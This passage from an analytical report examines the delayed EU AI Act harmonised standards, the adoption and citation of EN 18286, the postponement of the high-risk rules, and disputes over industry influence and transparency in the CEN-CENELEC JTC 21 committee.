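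The small drafting group is easier to defend than the deferred comments. Hundreds of people cannot write a technical text together, and the working groups can still comment on the result, although "final comments" gives them less control than they had. Deferring comments means publishing known faults in a document with legal effect, which is particularly hard to justify for standards on bias, where the people harmed have little say in the drafting.

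So far the measures don't seem to have saved much time. The standards on datasets and bias were still in development in July 2026, nine months after the decision, and the first standard to finish did go to a formal vote.

### How EN 18286 got through

WG 2 agreed unanimously on the draft of EN 18286 on 14 October 2025, and the public enquiry ran until 22 January 2026. The draft's project record shows that the formal vote closed on 11 June, and CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) also dates the approval to June. Digital Policy Alert dates the adoption to 12 July, but the national bodies had approved the text by then, so the later date may reflect an administrative step. CEN-CENELEC announced the standard's publication on 30 July.

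The Commission cited it through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, which took effect on 14 October, exactly a year after the working group's agreement. The Commission took about eleven weeks from the announcement of publication, faster than its 2026 average for citations, which CEN-CENELEC puts at 0.7 years. Early checking probably helped, since the Commission had promised to assess all the requested standards before their public enquiries.

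A year from agreed draft to citation is a useful estimate for the other standards. At that pace, a working group would need to agree on its draft by early December 2026 for providers to have a cited standard when the first high-risk rules apply on 2 December 2027. The other standards may take longer, because EN 18286 had an easier subject and a unanimous working group.

### The Digital Omnibus and the case for delay

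On 19 November 2025, with the standards still far off, the Commission proposed a change to the law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which would have linked the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of harmonised standards and other support. Providers would not have had to comply without standards, but they could not have known far in advance when the rules would begin. Because companies take part in the committee's drafting, the proposal would also have given any company that wanted the rules to start later a reason to slow that work.

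Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates. The rules will apply to the high-risk uses listed in the Act from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned, and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026 and the Council took its decision on 29 June, according to Council of the EU (2026). The law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), is dated 8 July and appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July, nine days before the first high-risk rules would have applied.

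According to its preamble, the compliance burden is heavier than expected because of delays in the standards and in setting up national authorities and conformity assessment. The Commission also missed its deadline of 2 February 2026 for guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, the second date it had missed for them, according to Digital Watch's *Commission delays high risk AI guidance*.

Much of the evidence for a delay came from interviews with 23 European organisations that develop AI, including the French model developer Mistral and the defence company Helsing. *European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025) found that these organisations needed at least twelve months to apply the standards but would have about six, from the expected completion of most standards around the turn of 2026 to August 2026. The interviewees also expected significant annual costs, which burden start-ups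 and other small firms most.

The central estimate is believable, because a provider has to read a standard, compare it with its own practice, run new tests and perhaps collect new data, and would have to do this for several standards at once. The German industry association Bitkom asked for 24 more months in *Creating Competitive AI Act Standards*, and Clancy (2026) reported in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that banks welcomed the postponement. However, companies facing a new rule have reason to overstate how long they need, and 23 hand-picked interviewees cannot represent the whole market. The researchers also have ties to the industry: Kilian runs an AI testing company, CertifAI, and sits on the board of the German AI Association; Ebel works for CertifAI; and Jäck works for the policy institute of the investment firm General Catalyst.

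In September 2025 the Danish presidency of the Council asked member states whether the late standards could justify pausing the AI Act's implementation. They were divided, according to Agence Europe's *EU27 remain divided over potential postponement of implementation of AI Act*.

The best argument against waiting for the standards is that they were never compulsory, as a Commission spokesperson noted in April 2025 (Kroet, *EU Commission ready to step in if AI standards delayed*, 2025). A job applicant rejected by biased software in early 2027 goes without the Act's protection because a committee was late in writing optional standards. Firms that prepared early have also spent money that their slower competitors could put off spending.

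Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, objects from the opposite position, as she thinks the Act requires too much of high-risk systems. In her view, the changes are "more cosmetic than real" and have only given the EU more time.

Some delay was reasonable, because the original timetable would have favoured firms that could afford to work out compliance for themselves. But the extra time is running out as it did before. If the risk management standard appears on 30 March 2027 as planned, providers will have eight months to apply it before the December deadline. They will have six months for the logging standard, planned for 30 May, which Kilian and colleagues' interviewees said was too short. They will probably have even less time for the standards on accuracy, robustness, data quality and bias. The fixed dates do at least remove the incentive to stall, since the rules will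 now apply whether or not the standards are ready.

### Fallbacks and reform

The Commission has been reluctant to issue technical rules of its own. In April 2025 its spokesperson mentioned possible "temporary alternative solutions" to guide providers. By the time it answered the Ombudsman, it was "concerned by the delay" and had urged CEN and CENELEC to act, but it still planned no common specifications. It said any alternative would have to be ready when the legal obligations began to apply.

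There is a practical case for this reluctance. Common specifications on robustness or bias would face the same scientific gaps that have delayed JTC 21, and the Commission would need people to write them. But if the Commission waits to see whether the last standards are good enough before starting on replacements, these will almost certainly come too late for December 2027.

On 6 October 2026 the Commission proposed to reform the whole EU standard-setting system. It wants to cut the average time for a standard from six years to four, The Brussels Times reported. The proposal would clarify the use of common specifications, set clearer deadlines for requested standards and allow wider use of technical specifications from outside the official system. Other standards organisations could contribute, and providers could use interim results to support their claims of conformity. Smaller companies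 would also get more representation, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026).

CEN and CENELEC had argued before the proposal that faster drafting alone could not fix the system. By their count, the Commission takes 1.7 years on average to prepare and adopt a request, they cannot start work until it does, and its later checks lengthen the drafting. The argument is fair for standards in general but weak for JTC 21, which had its request before the law was final.

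Clearer deadlines would not have helped JTC 21 much either, since it knew its deadlines and missed them. The provision on interim results could help more, because it might let a provider rely to some extent on an advanced draft, such as the one on risk management, until the final text is ready. But Parliament and the Council still have to agree to the reform, and even the urgent Digital Omnibus took them eight months.

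## Does industry dominate the writing of the standards?

Companies that must comply with the AI Act also help write the standards for it. CEN and CENELEC do not publish who JTC 21's experts work for, so outsiders cannot check how many come from industry. Two attempts to count them in early 2025 reached opposite conclusions.

### A head count from LinkedIn

The better known count comes from Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025), a study by a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying. Its researchers searched LinkedIn for variations of "JTC21". They added people whom other users' posts clearly described as taking part, and a few more from speaker profiles for talks and conferences. They found 143 people:

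| Employer | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others (the remainder) | 29 | 20% |

The study's headline figure of 55% counts consultancies together with corporations. The study does not break down the other 45%, which presumably includes staff of standards bodies and public authorities.

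More than half of the corporate representatives worked for European companies, usually one per company, though Philips and the testing firm DEKRA had two each. Nearly a quarter worked for US corporations. The researchers found four current employees of Microsoft, four of IBM, two of Amazon and at least one of Google, and others from Intel, Oracle and Qualcomm. Huawei had four. The US group is only about a tenth of the 143, so the head count is much better evidence for a claim about industry than for the study's subtitle, "How Big Tech sets its own AI standards".

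The researchers acknowledge that their list is incomplete and that they could not confirm everyone on it, although several sources told them it looked accurate. Some groups seem likely to advertise their membership more than others, though the researchers see no reason to think so. A consultant who sells advice on the AI Act can win clients by mentioning JTC 21 on LinkedIn, while an official in a ministry gains little from it.

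The study's figures on national committees are more reliable, because a few national bodies publish lists of committee members. Industry made up more than half of the French AI committee, and civil society 4%. Two of the 89 members of the British committee came from civil society. In the Netherlands, 30 of 52 members came from industry. These committees decide how their countries vote in JTC 21.

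### The committee's own survey

On 14 March 2025, two months after the study came out, JTC 21's inclusiveness task group launched a questionnaire asking the experts in the working groups about their nationality, their gender and the interests they represented. The European Commission told the Ombudsman in its reply that, according to the results, civil society, public authorities, academics and independents together make up more than half of the experts. The Commission gave no figure for any of these groups and did not say how many experts had answered. The results are on CEN-CENELEC's internal platform, which the public cannot see.

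In January the Commission had taken the opposite view, writing in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) that "industry still represents the majority of participants", though it had no official figures at the time.

Both counts could be accurate, because they did not cover the same people. The campaigners found 143, the Commission knew of more than 200 registered experts that January, and by July the committee's chair spoke of more than 1,000 (perhaps including members of national committees). Experts who care about inclusiveness may also have been more likely to answer a questionnaire about it than, say, engineers at software companies.

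Consultants alone could account for the difference. Corporate Europe Observatory counted all 24 as industry, but a freelance consultant might well tick "independent" on a form. If just seven did so, industry's share of the same 143 people would fall slightly below half.

Neither label is obviously right. Deloitte and Ernst & Young each had several people on the committee, and nobody outside knows which clients, if any, they had in mind. Some of the study's sources said that large corporations pay consultants to speak for them in countries where the corporations have no office.

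CEN and CENELEC could fairly easily count experts by employer, since experts already confirm their employer and any separate sponsor when they sign the list of participants. A useful count would show how many people from each type of employer have registered for each working group and how many regularly attend, and would list consultants separately with their clients. Measuring influence would also require knowing who wrote the first drafts, whose comments the group accepted, and what positions companies and others took in the national committees before each vote.

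### How much influence do the large companies have?

Most members of a standards committee do little of the writing. An officer in one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people keep track of the work and at most five write the standards. A company that can pay an employee to be one of those five has influence far beyond its share of the membership. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who used to take part in standard-setting, pointed out that such a company may also have an internal policy ready to offer as a first draft.

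Multinationals can also join the national body in every country where they have a branch. One expert described a meeting in which people from seven countries voiced very similar opinions, giving the appearance of consensus, but all of them turned out to have the same line manager. Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations. They had to present the position their national body had agreed, but a head of delegation can still choose how hard to argue for it.

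The study also emphasises hospitality. Microsoft co-hosted a plenary meeting in its Dublin office in February 2024, and Amazon sponsored the one in Turin that November. The European Commission replied that the national body chooses the venue and that the meeting after Dublin took place at a university in Bath. Such hospitality is weak evidence of influence over a text.

Many of these accounts come from anonymous sources or known critics, and a campaign group chose whom to interview. The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard edited by a Microsoft employee, is a better test because its outcome is public. According to an expert who sat on both committees, large US technology companies pushed hard for JTC 21 to use the standard for quality management. The companies lost, and JTC 21 wrote EN 18286 instead. But the dispute delayed the start of that work by more than a year, and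 some interviewees suspected that the companies had intended this.

So the large companies could slow the committee down but could not get their preferred text, at least on a question where the Commission had made clear what it would reject. They may do better on matters where the Commission has no firm view, such as how much robustness testing is enough. Hallensleben told the campaigners that many stakeholders "prefer standards that focus on best practice rather than enforceable requirements".

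### Unions, consumers and small firms

EU law gives the four recognised stakeholder organisations a right to take part. The European Commission puts its average annual grants to them at €1.65 million for SBS (small firms), €1.37 million for ANEC (consumers), €833,000 for ECOS (the environment) and €366,000 for ETUC (workers). The total of about €4.2 million a year has to cover all their work on standards, from toys to machinery.

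ANEC has experts in all of JTC 21's working groups and set up its own task force on AI and consumers in April 2025. ECOS mostly just follows the work. Other groups take part without this formal status, including 5Rights (which campaigns for children's rights online), Equinet (a network of national equality bodies) and Algorithm Audit (a Dutch non-profit).

SBS and ETUC proposed the inclusiveness task group, which began work in January 2023. It meets monthly and helps produce the public newsletter on AI standards, which had about 500 subscribers when CEN-CENELEC described it to the Ombudsman. After its survey, the group proposed measures to make the process more inclusive, but these are also on the internal platform.

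Participation takes a lot of time. Natalia Giorgi of ETUC told the campaigners that gathering her members' feedback while attending meetings was a full-time job. Experts typically pay for their own travel and hotels, and one from a non-profit needed nine months to get access to the documents. The four organisations also have no automatic right to join SC 42, where some of JTC 21's texts originate. Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the European consumer organisation BEUC, said taking part there as well would require doubling their resources.

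Lacking a vote matters less in a working group than in the committee as a whole, because working groups proceed by consensus and anyone's well-argued objection can change a text. Civil society experts told the campaigners that their own work in these groups was making a difference, especially on fundamental rights. But once a draft goes out to the countries, the four organisations can only try to persuade national committees, where civil society is often nearly absent.

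Governments have done little to help. In the European Commission's *Workstream 3 NSBs peer-review (including SMEs and civil society inclusiveness)* (2024), eight of the 14 member states that answered had no contact point for small firms, societal groups or academics who wanted to take part in national standard-setting. Commenting from outside is easier, since CEN reports that 31 of its national members (91%) had an online platform for this in 2025.

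Of the four, SBS holds the strongest position, as convenor of WG 2. A convenor runs the meetings and judges when the group has reached consensus. SBS's role counts against the idea that multinationals run everything, but not against the idea that industry does, since small firms are part of industry too. Small firms share the consumer groups' interest in limiting the power of large companies, but not necessarily their interest in strict requirements.

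### Why firms are there at all

The Commission does not consider a large industry presence a fault. It told the Ombudsman that turning legal requirements into technical specifications takes "highly technical profiles and industry expertise", and that companies are the main users of the finished standards. A bias test protects people only if developers can run it, and the people who know whether they can run it mostly work for developers. JTC 21 already has too few people who can write technical text, so excluding the companies' engineers would delay its standards and probably make them worse.

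This is a good argument for including companies, but not for letting each one send several people through different countries or for keeping the public from knowing who they are.

### Who may see the papers?

JTC 21's agendas, minutes and lists of participants are not public. In January 2025 the Commission gave data protection and copyright as the reasons, and added that anyone could see the documents by joining through their national body.

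Under the CEN-CENELEC code of conduct, participants who use information from outside the official minutes without prior consent must reveal "neither the identity nor the affiliation of other participants". Corporate Europe Observatory quotes the rule without that condition, which makes it seem broader than it is. The full rule resembles the Chatham House rule, under which people may repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. But participants seem to interpret it more broadly. One told the campaigners that they could not even discuss who was on the committee.

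In May 2025 the campaigners asked the Commission for the experts' affiliations and for WG 2's agendas and minutes. The Commission replied in August that the department responsible did not receive the agendas and minutes directly, and that it neither held nor had access to documents showing affiliations. The platform names only the national body that appointed each expert. The answer about the minutes is rather weak, because five AI Office officials can open JTC 21's folders on the platform. The campaigners did not ask the Commission to review its refusal.

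Two rulings of the EU's Court of Justice bear on the dispute. In *James Elliott* (2016), a case about defective stone under a building in Ireland, the Court held that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law even though a private body wrote it, and that the Commission must subject the work of standards bodies to "detailed monitoring". In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), two non-profits had asked the Commission for copies of harmonised standards, most of them on toys. Standards bodies normally sell such standards, but the Court ruled that there was an overriding public interest in disclosing them because people must have free access to the law.

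The Commission accepts both rulings but says that they do not open up drafts or working papers. Its reasoning runs as follows:

- A harmonised standard has legal effects only once the Commission has cited it.
- Until then it is not part of EU law, and neither are the minutes, agendas and experts' contributions behind it.
- The public interest that the Court recognised in 2024 therefore does not apply to them.
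- Without such an interest, the Commission must refuse access to documents whose release would harm commercial interests, and CEN and CENELEC live partly from selling standards.

By the same reasoning, anyone should now be able to obtain EN 18286 from the Commission on request, since its citation took effect in October 2026.

The argument is plausible for draft texts, because a free draft might well replace some sales of the finished standard. It is much weaker for a list of employers, which nobody would buy instead of a standard. The Court has not decided the point. Its 2024 ruling took no position on agendas, minutes or lists of participants, according to the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*.

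### The Ombudsman's inquiry

On 16 July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, make minutes and working documents public, and ensure a better balance of interests. It cited as a model the rules for the Commission's own expert groups, which advise on new laws and policies.

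The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened case 1974/2025/MIK on 26 September. In her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she noted that JTC 21 would have to make "broader discretionary choices" as well as technical ones. She also found it hard to reconcile the case law with the Commission's earlier statement that it was not responsible for what standards bodies produce or how they produce it.

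In a more careful reply dated 12 February 2026, the Commission now accepted responsibility for monitoring the process and checking the result. M/613 also requires CEN and CENELEC to report every six months on how they have helped small firms and societal groups take part. But the Commission rejected the expert-group model because members of expert groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest. That rule would exclude every company that provides AI systems from JTC 21.

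The Commission is right about that rule, but people could be required to disclose an interest without being banned from having one. A Microsoft engineer could name her employer, a consultant could name his clients, and both could keep drafting. The Commission's only answer on disclosure was that someone would have to assess how it would affect CEN-CENELEC's business model.

In April 2026 Anjinho wrote that the reply had clarified the Commission's monitoring and its efforts on inclusiveness, but that transparency remained a problem. She asked for a meeting before 16 June to discuss what legal means the Commission had to demand more openness. She closed the case on 25 November, finding no maladministration. According to the European Ombudsman's official summary, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found that the Commission had taken concrete steps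 to keep the standards bodies accountable, that it subjects their standards to "meaningful substantive review", and that it was working to increase civil society's participation.

She also encouraged the Commission to press standards bodies for more transparent procedures and made non-binding suggestions on how to do so, which the summary does not list. CEN and CENELEC are private organisations outside her remit, so she could judge only how the Commission had supervised them. She found no maladministration by the Commission, but the summary includes no finding on whether industry dominates JTC 21.

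### Should private bodies settle questions about rights?

Some critics would object to JTC 21 even if its membership were balanced. Harmonised standards used to deal with matters such as whether a toy catches fire. The AI Act is the first law to use them to show compliance with fundamental rights, according to the researchers Mélanie Gornet and Winston Maxwell, whom Corporate Europe Observatory cites. The Act says that the remaining risks of a high-risk system must be "acceptable", so someone has to decide which risks qualify. Giorgi accepts that leaving technical details out of the law is helpful, but does not accept that private organisations should make decisions about fundamental rights.

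*Standardised bias?*, an article in Internet Policy Review, describes a dilemma that other commentators have also raised. Standards bodies can answer such questions themselves, though they arguably lack the legitimacy, or they can seek consensus among groups with conflicting interests, which may be impossible while experts still disagree about how to detect and reduce bias.

The Commission's main reply is that public authorities make the final decision, because the Commission assesses the standards and authorities can object to them later. It has also told CEN and CENELEC to gather expertise in fundamental rights, and says that far more fundamental rights experts take part than in work on other product safety laws. These safeguards protect against a bad standard, but they help less with a question that has no technically correct answer, because a reviewer can check whether a test is reproducible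 but not whether a committee has chosen the right amount of discrimination to tolerate.

Suppose CV-screening software shortlists 20% of applicants under 50 and 17% of equally qualified older ones. A standard can properly specify how to measure that gap and how large a sample the test needs, but legislators and judges should decide whether three percentage points is acceptable. If JTC 21 sets a limit, a private committee will have decided how much age discrimination the presumption of conformity covers. Without one, each provider chooses its own limit, and a company can, as Shrishak warns, complete every required step and still do harm.

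The presumption of conformity does not cover equality law, so an older applicant whom the software rejects can still sue the employer.
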